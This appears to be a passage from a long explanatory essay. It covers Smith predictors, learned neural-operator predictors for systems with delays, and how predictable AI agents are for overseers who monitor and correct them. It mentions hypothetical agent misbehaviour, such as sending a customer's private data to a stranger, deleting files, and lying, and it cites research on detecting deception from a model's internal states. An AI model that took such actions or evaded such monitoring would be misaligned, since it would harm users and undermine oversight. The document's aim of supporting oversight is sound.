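Because a sine is never larger than its angle, Wafi obtains a simpler test, in which the loop is stable if |δ| times the largest magnitude of ωΦ is below 1. A timing error that hardly affects slow changes can reverse the effect of fast ones, so a loop that responds to fast changes needs a more accurate estimate of the delay.

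### A worked example

Grimholt and Skogestad (2018), in *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, work through the plant

exp(−s) / (s + 1)

The plant's output doesn't change for 1 second after a command. It then moves towards its new level, covering 63% of the distance in the next second, so the plant's time constant is also 1 second. The choice of seconds as the unit is arbitrary. The Smith predictor gives the loop a time constant of 0.3 seconds, making it more than three times as fast as the plant alone.

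The designed response is Φ = 1/(0.3s + 1). The size of ωΦ rises with frequency towards 1/0.3, so Wafi's simpler test requires |δ|/0.3 to be below 1. This guarantees that the loop is stable if the delay error is less than 0.3 seconds either way. Using the sine itself raises the guaranteed limit to about 0.44 seconds.

Grimholt and Skogestad calculated that the loop becomes unstable for errors from −0.66 to −0.45, from 0.48 to 0.85, and above 1.38. When the model's delay is 1 second, the loop behaves as follows for different real delays:

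| Real delay (seconds) | Loop |
|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | Stable |
| 0.34 to 0.55 | Unstable |
| 0.55 to 1.48 | Stable |
| 1.48 to 1.85 | Unstable |
| 1.85 to 2.38 | Stable |
| Above 2.38 | Unstable |

Surprisingly, a delay that is shorter than expected can make the loop unstable, even though shorter delays normally help. Also surprisingly, a delay of 2 seconds is safe while a delay of 1.6 seconds is not.

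Both follow from the frequencies at which the loop amplifies an oscillation. An ordinary controller amplifies only slow oscillations, but this Smith predictor also amplifies a narrow band of fast ones. These repeat every 1.1 to 1.3 seconds, calculated from Grimholt and Skogestad's formula for the loop. Whether a fast oscillation grows depends on when the corrections arrive. Similarly, a push that helps a swing along will slow it if delayed by half a swing, and help again if delayed by a whole one. The middles of the first two unstable ranges are 1.2 seconds apart, which is one period of the fast oscillation.

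Once the error passes 1.38 seconds, slow oscillations grow as well. The loop stays unstable at every larger error because the slow band extends down to frequency zero. However long the delay becomes, some oscillation in the band is slow enough for its corrections to arrive when they reinforce it most.

*Some remarks on Smith predictors* (Morarescu, Niculescu and Gu, 2006) gives a geometric way to find the frequencies at which a delay error can start an oscillation. At the edge of instability, three arrows must form a triangle. One has length 1, and the other two, for the modelled delay and the real delay, each have the length of Φ. The two equal sides can only meet if each is at least 1/2 long, so no delay error can start an oscillation at a frequency where Φ is smaller than 1/2. In the worked example, this rules out oscillations with a period shorter than about 1.1 seconds.

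An engineer can also compute the exact stability boundary. *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL* (Appeltans and Michiels, 2023) does this for the same plant with a different controller, using a grid of 201 delays and 451 delay errors. Such a map shows isolated unstable regions that testing a few likely delays could miss, but it requires an accurate model of everything except the delay.

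### Aggressive tuning

Delay errors cause more trouble the more strongly the controller acts on the prediction. Suppose the bather corrects the whole predicted error every second instead of half of it. With a perfect model, the tap reaches 38 degrees in one second. But if the model assumes the pipe holds two seconds' worth of water and it really holds three, the model predicts water at 38 degrees at the third second while the bather still feels 30, so they turn the tap up to 46. This unnecessary correction causes another residual three seconds later, and by the fifteenth second the tap has swung down to 14 degrees and then up to 62.

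If the bather corrects only half of the predicted error, the same mistake about the pipe makes the tap overshoot by about 2 degrees before it settles.

Palmor showed in 1980 how far this can go. According to Grimholt and Skogestad, Palmor found that a Smith predictor with very high gains can pass the two classical tests of robustness and still tolerate only an arbitrarily small delay error. The gain margin is how much stronger the loop's reactions could become before it turned unstable. The phase margin is how much later they could become, measured as a fraction of an oscillation. Neither is a time in seconds. To convert the phase margin into a delay margin, an engineer divides it by the frequency at which the loop stops amplifying:

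delay margin = phase margin / frequency

A phase margin of 1 radian, about a sixth of a cycle, allows an extra delay of 1 second at a frequency of 1 radian per second, but only 0.01 seconds at 100 radians per second. Aggressive tuning raises the frequency, so the delay margin can shrink to almost nothing while the phase margin still looks adequate. In the worked example, the error allowed by the simpler test always equals the closed-loop time constant, so making the loop ten times faster reduces the allowed error from 0.3 to 0.03 seconds.

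Errors in the predictor's model of the plant's behaviour can matter even more than errors in its estimate of the delay. Hajdu and Insperger studied a plant that moves like a weight on a spring. Without friction, even the slightest overestimate of the spring's stiffness can make the loop unstable, whereas a slight underestimate does no harm. A little friction removes this extreme sensitivity, but the range of workable controller settings still shrank sharply when the overestimate grew from 10% to 12%.

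### How much error predictor feedback tolerates

Krstic proved that for linear plants, including unstable ones, and nominal delays of any length, a loop with predictor feedback stays stable if the true delay is longer or shorter than the model's by less than some margin. This is compatible with Palmor's finding, because each controller's margin is above zero, but making the controller more aggressive can bring the margin arbitrarily close to zero.

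Krstic's proof does not give the size of the margin, but *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2012) derives explicit bounds. In one example, the delay is 1 second and deviations in the unstable plant grow by a factor of 2.7 each second without feedback. The feedback strength, g, must exceed 1 to overcome this growth. With a perfect prediction, the closed loop has a time constant of 1/(g − 1) seconds. Putting four values of g into the paper's formula gives these guarantees.

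| Feedback strength g | Closed-loop time constant (seconds) | Delay error certain to be safe (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These guarantees hold even if the delay changes abruptly within the allowed range. Karafyllis and Krstic found that a constant error can be about twice as large. Even so, a controller that corrects deviations within about a tenth of a second needs to know the delay to within a few per cent, and the guarantee for even the gentlest controller in the table covers errors of only up to 17%.

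Flight tests suggest that the choice of predictor matters as well. *Predictor-Based Time Delay Control of A Hex-Jet Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2025) compares a Smith predictor with a state predictor on a jet-powered drone. Both worked with an extra delay of five samples. When the drone carried an added payload that the model did not include, the Smith predictor's root-mean-square error rose by 2.2% and the state predictor's by 24.1%. With larger delays, the state predictor could become unstable and make the flight fail, while the Smith predictor kept working. Tests on one drone cannot settle which design is better in general, but they show that a real machine can tolerate considerable mismatch with its model under a moderately tuned predictor.

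### Whether the predictor earns its place

Grimholt and Skogestad argue that most of this effort is unnecessary. Over 95% of industrial control loops use a PI controller, which reacts to the present error and to the sum of past errors. A PID controller also reacts to how fast the error is changing, which is a simple form of prediction because it extends the current trend without a model of the plant.

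They compared the three designs on plants with a delay of 1 and various time constants. To compare them fairly, they tuned every controller to the same robustness, measured by the loop's largest amplification of an oscillation at any frequency. They added up the error that followed sudden disturbances at the plant's input and output. The table shows how much each design improved on PI control at one typical level of robustness.

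| Plant's time constant | Smith predictor | PID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a pure delay) | 11% better | Same as PI |
| 1 | 23% better | 27% better |
| 8 | 17% better | 33% better |
| 20 | 8% worse | 35% better |

The predictor beat PID only on the pure delay, where prediction should help most. Even there the gain was small, largely because much of the error is unavoidable. After a sudden disturbance of size 1, no controller can have any effect until one delay has passed, so the total error is at least 1. At a similar level of robustness, the total was 1.61 with the PI controller and 1.45 with the Smith predictor, a reduction of 0.16 out of a possible 0.61.

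On the slowest plant, the Smith predictor did worse because the plant's slow dynamics remain in its response to input disturbances. The comparison also understates the predictor's weakness, because the common measure of robustness does not account for delay errors. As Grimholt and Skogestad tuned the Smith predictor more tightly, its delay margin suddenly collapsed, while those of PI and PID declined smoothly. They conclude that engineers can safely "forget the Smith predictor" and use a well-tuned PI or PID controller.

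The best reply is that their result covers one kind of predictor on one kind of plant. Their plants are all stable and simple, and move smoothly to a new level after a command. Krstic considers prediction indispensable for long delays, and Krstic's proofs extend to unstable plants of any complexity, whereas Smith's original design cannot handle unstable plants. The present error and its trend are not enough to predict how dozens of commands already on their way will affect such a plant.

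Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, makes the more basic argument that compensating for a delay is intrinsic to controlling a delayed system. To know what such a system will do next, an engineer needs to know its present condition and every command still in transit, just as the state of the shower includes the water in the pipe. A controller that uses the full state therefore has to account for those commands, and the natural way to do so is to run them through a model.

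A predictor also lets an engineer reuse a controller designed for a process without delay. Wafi trained a neural-network controller on a simulated, delay-free process with a time constant of 156 seconds, then tested it with delays from 5 to 300 seconds. Without a predictor, the controller worked with delays up to about 20 seconds. With a Smith predictor, tracking was similar across the delays tested, even after Wafi made the process unstable. However, Wafi's stability theorem does not cover the unstable process, and a time-limited test can look successful while the difference between the plant and the model is still small.

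The evidence suggests that a tuned PID controller is better for a simple, stable plant, and that prediction becomes worth its risks as the plant grows more complex, less stable or more distant. AI agents are not simple plants, but anyone proposing to steer them by prediction should still compare it with plain delayed feedback at the same level of robustness. Grimholt and Skogestad's results show that much of a predictor's apparent advantage can disappear in that comparison.

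### Acting less hard on the prediction

The bather who corrected half the predicted error coped with a mistake that the bather who corrected all of it could not. The worked example and the table of feedback strengths also show that the more strongly a controller acts on a prediction, the more accurate the prediction has to be. By analogy, a rough forecast of an AI agent is good enough for an overseer who uses it only to choose which logs to read first, but the forecast has to be much better if it can automatically stop or redirect the agent many times an hour.

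Control engineers have several ways to give up some speed so that a controller better tolerates errors in its model. MathWorks, an engineering software company, filters the residual before it reaches the controller in its version of the Smith predictor. This smoothing keeps the controller from reacting strongly to a brief discrepancy, which may come from a timing error rather than a real disturbance. A controller can also monitor the residual for signs that the model has failed.

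Grimholt and Skogestad describe a limit on the loop's strength that stops it from amplifying fast oscillations. As with a PID controller, the loop then becomes unstable only if the real delay is too long. This protection depends on the rest of the model being accurate, since slightly underestimating how strongly the plant responds can bring the fast oscillations back.

When the delay is uncertain, Krstic suggests designing for the lower end of the expected range. Krstic conjectured that overestimating the delay is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the proof was harder for overestimates. Grimholt and Skogestad's example supports this only slightly, since the loop becomes unstable when the model's delay is 0.45 seconds too long or 0.48 seconds too short.

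## Stability results for learned predictors

Most of the guarantees so far concern linear plants, where doubling every command doubles the response. A robot arm is nonlinear because the effect of a torque at one joint depends on the angles and speeds of all the others. A controller can still act on a predicted state, but the prediction is slow to compute, so researchers have begun to train neural networks to supply it. They have also proved that the resulting control loop stays stable under certain conditions.

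### Acting on the state one delay ahead

The state X is the list of numbers that describes a plant's present condition, such as the angle and speed of every joint. Its rate of change, f, depends on the state and on the command sent D seconds ago:

rate of change of X at time t = f(X(t), U(t − D))

Suppose an engineer already has a rule κ that would control the plant well without the delay, by computing each command from the current state. A command sent now will act D seconds from now, so predictor feedback applies the same rule to the state expected at that moment:

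U(t) = κ(P(t))

P(t) = X(t) + ∫ f(P(θ), U(θ)) dθ, with θ running from t − D to t

Here θ is the time at which a command was sent, and P(θ) is the state the plant will be in when that command arrives. The integral adds up the changes in the state as the commands in transit take effect. P appears on both sides because each change depends on the state that earlier changes produced. For most nonlinear plants nobody can write down the solution, so a computer has to work through the delay in small steps and refine the answer repeatedly. Krstic proved in 2010 that a controller using the exact P brings a broad class of nonlinear plants to their target from any starting state, however long the delay.

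The simplest example is a plant whose state is a single number x. Its deviations grow by a factor of 2.7 each second if nothing corrects them. The rate of change of x is x plus the delayed command, and the rule κ is −2x. Without a delay, the deviation would shrink by 63% every second. Suppose the delay is 2 seconds, x starts at 1 and no commands are in transit. The predictor calculates that x will be 7.4 when the first command arrives, so that command is −14.8. x is 7.4 when it arrives, as predicted, and from then on shrinks as it would without a delay.

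Bhan, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Operators for Predictor Feedback Control of Nonlinear Delay Systems*, trained a neural network to output P directly. Their network is a neural operator, which takes a whole function as input, in this case the record of commands over the last D seconds.

### The theorem

Their stability theorem makes four assumptions. The state must not become infinite in a finite time, because the first command takes D seconds to arrive. The rule κ must bring the plant to its target from any state when there is no delay. A bounded disturbance to κ's commands must push the plant only a bounded distance off target, a property called input-to-state stability. And f must be Lipschitz over the operating range, which means that f changes by at most a constant C times the total change in the state and the command. In the example, C is 1.

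The theorem also requires a uniform bound, ε, on the network's error. The difference between the network's estimate, P̂, and P must not exceed ε for any state and any record of commands in the operating range. A bound on the average error is not enough. Bhan and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, some neural operator meets the bound, but their proof does not give the network size or the amount of training data needed.

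If ε is small enough and the plant starts close enough to its target, then at every later time

size of the state + largest command in transit ≤ β(starting size, t) + α(ε)

The term β depends on how far from the target the plant started and fades to zero with time. The term α(ε) remains; it is zero for a perfect predictor and rises with ε. The plant therefore settles within some distance of its target instead of reaching it exactly, which is what "practical" means in practical stability. In the example, a prediction that is off by at most ε makes the command off by at most 2ε, and x settles within 2ε of zero. For more complicated plants, the theorem proves that α exists but does not give its value.

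The result is called semiglobal practical stability. A global guarantee would cover every starting state with one controller, whereas with a semiglobal one the engineer chooses any range of starting states in advance. The network then has to be accurate over a larger range, because the plant can drift further before the first command arrives. To handle a start at 1 with a delay of 2 seconds, the example's network must cover states up to at least 7.4 and commands up to 14.8. With a delay of 5 seconds, it must cover states up to 148 and commands up to 297.

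Bajraktari, Bhan and colleagues (2025), in *Delay compensation of multi-input distinct delay nonlinear systems via neural operators*, extended the theorem to plants whose inputs have different delays, such as a vehicle that responds sooner to steering than to braking. The errors of the separate predictors add up, so with three inputs each predictor must be three times as accurate. Their theorem guarantees stability when ε is below the permitted threshold. It does not prove instability above the threshold, although they write that the system becomes unstable there.

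### Why a bounded error has a bounded effect

The proof treats commands in transit much like the water in the shower's pipe. For each command, let w be the difference between that command and the one κ would choose for the plant's state when the command arrives.

With an exact predictor, w is zero for every new command. The old commands run out of the pipe within D seconds, and the plant then behaves as if it had no delay. With a learned predictor, each new command enters the pipe with

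w = κ(P̂) − κ(P)

Let K be the controller's Lipschitz constant, so a prediction error of 1 changes the command by at most K. Then w is at most Kε. It reaches the plant D seconds later as a bounded disturbance, which the plant tolerates by assumption. The last step is to check that the state stays in the range where the error bound ε holds, which is why the theorem limits both ε and the starting state.

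The argument uses nothing about the predictor except its error bound, so it covers any black-box predictor that meets the bound, including recurrent networks and generative models. Earlier results for numerical predictors could guarantee that the plant reaches its target exactly, but they relied on details of the plant or the prediction method.

The error bound also rules out the growing residuals that a mismatch can cause with a Smith predictor, because the prediction error stays within ε whatever commands the controller sends, as long as the plant stays in range. The hard part is therefore showing that a real predictor has a small enough ε.

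### How sensitivity grows with the delay

Even an exact predictor gives a wrong answer if it starts from a wrong measurement. Bhan and colleagues prove that an error in the measured state or in the record of commands can grow in the prediction by at most a factor of

max(1, DC) × exp(DC)

With C = 1, the factor grows as follows.

| Delay D (seconds) | Largest possible growth of an input error |
|---|---|
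| 0.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 742 |

Only the product DC matters, so doubling the speed of the plant has the same effect as doubling the delay. In the example plant, an error of 0.01 in the measured state becomes an error of 1.5 in a 5-second prediction. The factor of 742 gives a higher upper bound of 7.4 because it also covers errors in the record of commands.

The factor is an upper limit, and some plants stay far below it because C measures how strongly a plant reacts to a change but not whether the reaction enlarges or damps the change. If deviations in the example shrank at the same rate instead of growing, C would still be 1, but an error of 0.01 in the state would fall to less than 0.0001 over a 5-second prediction. A long horizon is therefore most dangerous for plants that amplify small differences.

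A steep predictor is also harder to learn. If tiny differences in the input lead to large differences in the answer, the network generally needs more examples to reach the same ε.

### Gaps between observations

The theorem assumes that the controller measures the state continuously. Real sensors report at intervals, much as an overseer might read an agent's log once a minute. *Sampling-Horizon Neural Operator Predictors for Nonlinear Control under Delayed Inputs* (Bhan, Quawas and colleagues, 2026) proves semiglobal practical stability for two designs that use measurements reported at intervals.

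One design uses the network only when a measurement arrives. The controller then simulates the plant and its own commands until the next measurement. The simulation starts with an error of up to ε, which can grow over a gap of h seconds to at most

ε × exp(C(1 + K)h)

K appears because an error in the simulated state also changes the simulated commands. In the example, C is 1 and K is 2, so the limit is 1.35ε for a gap of 0.1 seconds, 20ε for 1 second and 403ε for 2 seconds. The limit is again higher than the actual error, which grows only 2.7 times over 1 second because the real plant receives the same mistaken commands as the simulated one.

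In the other design, the network predicts the whole stretch up to the next measurement, and the error term in the theorem is just ε. This works only if measurements arrive at equal intervals. The prediction task is also harder, because the network must reach the same accuracy D + h seconds ahead.

### Unknown and changing delays

An overseer seldom knows exactly when an instruction will take effect. In *Delay-adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems with Approximate Neural Operator Predictors*, Bhan, Krstic and Shi (2025) had the controller estimate a constant delay while it ran. The plant still settles near its target, but the guaranteed limit on its distance from the target now depends on the width of the range of possible delays as well as on ε.

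A simulation tested the method on a pair of interacting proteins, with a true delay of 1 and a starting estimate of 2. A network whose training was stopped early kept the proteins within a fairly wide range around the target. A fully trained network came closer but still brought the second protein to a concentration of 5.39 instead of 5.25. The estimate of the delay never reached the true value, though it came close enough for stability.

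This proof requires the controller to track which commands have not yet arrived. In the protein example, a sensor along the inlet pipe supplies that information. Without one, the controller has a record of what it sent but not of how much has arrived. A longer version, *Stabilization of nonlinear systems with unknown delays* (Bhan, Krstic and Shi, 2025), covers this case with a much weaker guarantee. The plant must start near its target, the initial estimate of the delay must be good, and the required ε may be "extremely small and inherently unachievable in practice".

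*Predictor-Based Output-Feedback Control of Linear Systems* (Bhan, Krstić and Shi, 2026) gives a stability result for linear plants with changing delays. The delay must stay below a fixed limit and grow by less than one second per second. When a reviewer reads every action of an agent that works faster than they do, the first condition fails because the delay grows for as long as the agent runs.

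### Experiments on simulated robots

In their original work, Bhan and colleagues tested the learned predictor on a five-joint arm. The work on sampled measurements used a six-joint arm, and Bajraktari and colleagues used a wheeled robot with separate delays for steering and driving. The table gives the results for the same type of network, a Fourier neural operator, in all three. The wheeled robot's times are for the finest resolution tested.

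| Simulated robot | Delay (seconds) | Training examples | Average error | Time per prediction, network | Time per prediction, numerical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-jointed arm | 0.5 | 250,000 | 0.00015 | 0.31 ms | 8.89 ms |
| Six-jointed arm | 0.2 | 20,000 | 0.0001 | about 1 ms | about 25 ms |
| Wheeled robot | 0.25 and 0.6 | 200,000 | 0.00000025 | 31 ms | 219 ms |

The networks' main advantage is speed. For the five-jointed arm with a delay of 1 second and steps of 0.01 seconds, one pass of the numerical method took 185 milliseconds and the network took 0.44. A controller that updates every 10 milliseconds could use the network but not the numerical method. The advantage disappears for easier calculations. At the coarsest resolution, the wheeled robot's network took 31 milliseconds and the numerical method took 9.

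The five-jointed arm had to follow a smooth wave. With the learned predictor, it remained stable in all 25 test runs, but its total tracking error was 1.01, compared with 0.52 with the numerical predictor. The six-jointed arm also tracked its target, even with noisy measurements that arrived at random intervals of 0.02 to 0.1 seconds.

Bhan and colleagues tested four types of network on the five-jointed arm, and accuracy on test data predicted control performance poorly. The network with the second-lowest test error, 0.0003, had the worst tracking error, 3.50. A controller's commands determine which states the plant visits, so a network can be accurate on average over the test data but inaccurate in those states.

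The tests were also fairly easy. All the training runs for the five-jointed arm began from the same posture, and the test runs began within about 3 degrees of it. The researchers added random errors to the predictor's output while generating the training data, so that the data would include what happens after a wrong prediction. But they used the same equations to generate the training data and to simulate the robot, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when the equations describe a real arm poorly.

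### Can an AI agent meet the assumptions?

These theorems apply to plants with known equations. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) offers a stability framework for AI agents, but notes that its assumptions, including bounds on sensitivity and on the effects of delay, may be hard to verify for language models. Checking the assumptions of the learned-predictor theorem one at a time shows where the difficulties are.

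**A measurable state.** An agent's own state is easier to measure than an arm's. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defines it as everything in the context window, the text the model is working from, plus any persistent memory. Whoever runs the agent can record both exactly. However, the overseer's plant also includes the files, websites and people the agent deals with, and the overseer can't copy a customer's intentions the way it can copy a sandbox. Partial measurements are enough for the linear plants with changing delays because the controller can reconstruct the rest of the state from known equations, but no such equations exist for a customer.

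The theorem also assumes that the same state and commands always lead to the same future. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes text generation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. A model that picks its words partly at random can take different actions from an identical context, so there is no single correct P, and even an ideal predictor will sometimes be wrong. Always picking the most likely word removes this randomness, but small rounding differences between runs can still change the output.

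**Smooth dynamics.** In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numerical form of a prompt and compared the resulting runs. The runs separated in sudden jumps rather than gradually. A language model calculates with continuous quantities but outputs one word at a time, so a tiny change can alter which word it outputs, after which the runs continue from different texts. No constant C can bound such a jump, so the sensitivity formula no longer applies.

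The proof that an accurate network exists also fails, because it relies on C. The rest of the theorem might still hold if someone could establish the error bound for an agent in another way.

The assumption that fails most clearly is that there is a corrective rule that works without delay. Such a rule would require an instruction or intervention that, delivered instantly, always brings the agent and everything it has affected back to the desired state. Stopping the agent is the most dependable intervention available, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has emailed a customer's private data to a stranger, no later command can restore the earlier state. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions appear irreversible, but the rule must work from every state, so even one irreversible action would violate the assumption.

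The theorem also requires that a small error in an intervention have a limited effect, and this is not guaranteed for text. Two commands that differ by one character can delete different folders. To use the theorem, an overseer would need a measure of distance under which being close to the target means being safe, and there is no accepted measure like this for agents.

**A bounded operating range.** A context window has a maximum length, so the number of possible contexts is finite, but it is far too large for any training set to cover. Farid points out that the context grows with every word, so a run never returns to an earlier state. A robot arm repeats similar movements, while an agent may open a web page that did not exist when its predictor was trained. An overseer can narrow the range by restricting the agent's tools, files and network access. This assumption is the easiest to approximate,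 but the restrictions limit the agent's uses.

**A worst-case error bound.** Developers usually measure a predictor's average accuracy, and the control engineers do much the same. Bhan, Quawas and colleagues suggest using the network's test error as an estimate of ε, and Bajraktari and colleagues suggest something similar. This may be a reasonable approximation for a smooth plant in a small range. But a predictor with an average error of 0.001 over 10,000 cases could be wrong by 10 in one of them, and failing to predict a rare harmful action hardly affects an agent predictor's average accuracy.

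Without these assumptions, an overseer has no proof that corrections based on forecasts will bring an agent back towards its goal, and no bound on how far it might stray. The proof is still useful because it shows that a prediction error affects the plant only through w, the difference between the command the controller sends and the one it should have sent. An overseer who can only allow or stop an action sends the right command whenever the forecast leads to the right choice, even if the forecast is wrong about every detail of the action. For this overseer, the important quantities are how often the forecast leads to the wrong choice and how much harm follows when it does.

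## How much of an AI agent's behaviour can be predicted

A forecast of an AI agent's behaviour only has to be right about the things the overseer's decision depends on. The difficulty varies with the prediction target and the information available to the predictor.

### What to predict, and from what

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug. One could try to predict its next action, such as the exact command it will run. One could also try to predict an event, such as whether the agent will delete a file outside the project within its next 30 actions, or the final outcome (whether the bug gets fixed). A developer about to release a new model usually wants to predict a rate instead, such as how many conversations in 100,000 will contain a lie.

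Coarse outcomes are generally easier to predict than detailed behaviour. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, point out that nobody needs to predict every movement of a self-driving car, only whether it will arrive safely. The movements depend on other drivers and pedestrians, and no amount of data will remove all of that randomness. But safe arrival may depend mostly on things the owner can check beforehand, such as fog and winding roads. The researchers imagine six cars that perform equally well on average. An owner can tell when to leave a car at home if nearly all its failures happen on winding roads, but not if they follow no visible pattern.

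A predictor can use the agent's past behaviour, its stated plan, its internal states (the numbers it computes while reaching a decision), or a simulation that runs a copy of the agent in simulated surroundings. Most overseers have a record of past behaviour. Reading internal states requires access to the inner workings of the agent's underlying model, which a company that rents the model usually lacks.

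### Errors over many steps

If a predictor gets each action right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n actions in a row right with probability pⁿ. A predictor with 95% accuracy therefore has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting 20 actions in a row right. The last column of the table is for 30 actions, as in the earlier example of a 2-minute delay.

| Accuracy per action | 5 actions all right | 20 actions all right | 30 actions all right |
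|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 97% |

For a 90% chance of getting all 30 right, the predictor would need an accuracy of about 99.65% per action.

In practice, a predictor's errors are seldom independent, so its accuracy on single actions doesn't determine how often it predicts a whole run correctly. With 95% accuracy on runs of 20 actions, it could get every action right in 95% of runs, if all its errors fell in the other 5%, or never get a whole run right, if it made exactly one error in each. An early error also tends to cause later ones, because the predictor bases its later predictions on a situation that never arose.

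The calculation counts every deviation as a failure, which is often too strict. If the agent reads two files in the opposite order from the forecast, its overseer probably doesn't care. A forecast of an event or an outcome can be correct despite many small mistakes about the steps leading to it.

### What past behaviour leaves open

Even a complete record of what an agent has done may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much can be predicted from such a record under favourable assumptions. They assumed that the agent acts as if it had a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what, and that it always chooses the best decision according to this model. They also assumed that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the setting where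 people have watched it.

They call such an agent weakly predictable in a new setting if an observer can rule out at least one decision. The observer can rule out a decision only if it would be worse than some alternative under every world model that fits the agent's past behaviour. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

Their worked example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Observers can see a blood-pressure marker, Z, and whether the patient recovers.

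| Type | Z | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 in everyone. Types 1 and 4 already had that value, so B still cures both and A still cures only type 4. The record doesn't show how the other three types respond when Z is 1, so B might cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and A anywhere from 20% to 80%.

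Because these ranges overlap, an observer cannot rule out the AI prescribing either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the record exactly. In one, A cures 20% and B cures 80%, so the AI would prescribe B. In the other, A cures 80% and B cures 40%, so it would prescribe A.

The ranges narrow as the new setting becomes more like the old one. If more than two thirds of the original patients had had a Z of 1, with the same recovery rates among them, B's worst case would have beaten A's best case and the observer could have ruled out A. Records from several settings also help. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no record can rule out any decision if the agent learns only that something about Z has changed, and not how.

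The limit applies to prediction from behaviour alone. The hospital could also run the AI on test cases in which Z is 1 and see what it prescribes. Software is easy to copy, so this is often the obvious approach with an AI agent, if the test resembles the new setting closely enough.

A record can be very informative in familiar settings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge probabilities, inferred a single underlying belief about each case from the answers, and used it to predict the models' decisions on the same case. For highly capable models, the inferred beliefs accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers they were used to predict. The method already had examples of each kind of decision, which Bellot's observer lacks.

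### Five moves ahead in a puzzle

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) reports an early experiment that compared several sources of information. The agents learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. The character cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

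The experiments covered three types of agent. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned world model before they act. DRC has no world model but behaves as if it plans, for example by playing better when it has more time to compute. IMPALA reacts to the position without planning.

For each agent, the researchers trained separate networks to predict the agent's next five actions and to predict whether the character would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. An action prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

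Given only the current position and action, the network predicted all five of MuZero's next actions 40% of the time. When it also received MuZero's plan, the line of play that MuZero had explored most often, it predicted all five 87% of the time. If errors were independent, accuracy per action would rise from 83% to 97%, and the chance of predicting 20 actions in a row would rise from about 3% to 57%. MuZero plans again after every move, so it could depart from the plan the network received.

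The internal states of DRC and IMPALA helped moderately in predicting their actions but not the event. The blue square had no effect on the reward, so these agents had probably learned to ignore it. An overseer who reads an agent's internal states could have the same problem predicting anything that matters to people but never affected the agent's training.

Chung and colleagues then ran copies of DRC and IMPALA in a learned world model for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the world model was almost identical to the real game. It also helped that the agents always took their top-ranked action, so a copy in the same position would do the same thing.

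The researchers next made the world model worse by shrinking it, making the game ignore a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or displaying the character slightly away from its true position. The shrunken model sometimes let the character push a box through a wall. Accuracy at predicting actions generally fell further with simulation than with explicit plans. MuZero can still make a usable plan with a rough model, but a simulated agent in such a model encounters positions it never saw in training and starts to behave oddly. Neither method was consistently more robust at predicting the event.

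### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent's actions are harder to predict than a Sokoban character's because the agent can write any command, while the character has only a handful of possible moves. Researchers have made the prediction easier by grouping actions into types. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) used past logs to map which type tends to follow which, and gave the map to a small language model as a guide. For the coding agent SWE-agent, the model predicted the next type correctly about 70% of the time. At that rate, it would get five in a row right about 17% of the time if its errors were independent.

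The details of an action are much harder to predict than its type. *SPORK* (2026), a method for speeding up agents, relies on a model's early guesses about its next tool call. The researchers made Qwen3-32B write a tool call immediately, before reasoning about the task, and compared it with the call the model made after reasoning normally. Across five benchmarks, the early call named the same tool as the later one 75 to 99.6% of the time, but its arguments matched exactly only 7.6 to 84% of the time. Arguments are details such as the search terms or the recipient of an email, and they often determine whether a call is harmless.

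On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 7.6% of the early guesses had the right arguments. The share rose to 61% when the model was four fifths of the way through its reasoning and 97.5% at the end. Exact forecasts therefore became reliable only when the agent was about to act, leaving an overseer very little time to use them.

A model's internal states can give some further warning of its behaviour. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecast a model's internal states during an answer before the model had written the first word, then used simple classifiers to check the forecast states for signs of behaviours such as deception. In all four groups of behaviour tested, these classifiers did better than ones that used only the model's states while it read the prompt, though some gains were small. Each forecast covers only one answer, but an agent's run may contain hundreds of actions.

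Predicting whether a run will succeed may need many labelled runs of the same task. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested whether successful and failed runs of the same task differ in their actions and the responses to them. A predictor fitted to one task did not transfer to others, and the number of labelled runs of that task limited its accuracy. An overseer whose agent gets a new task every day would never have enough labelled runs of any one task to fit such a predictor.

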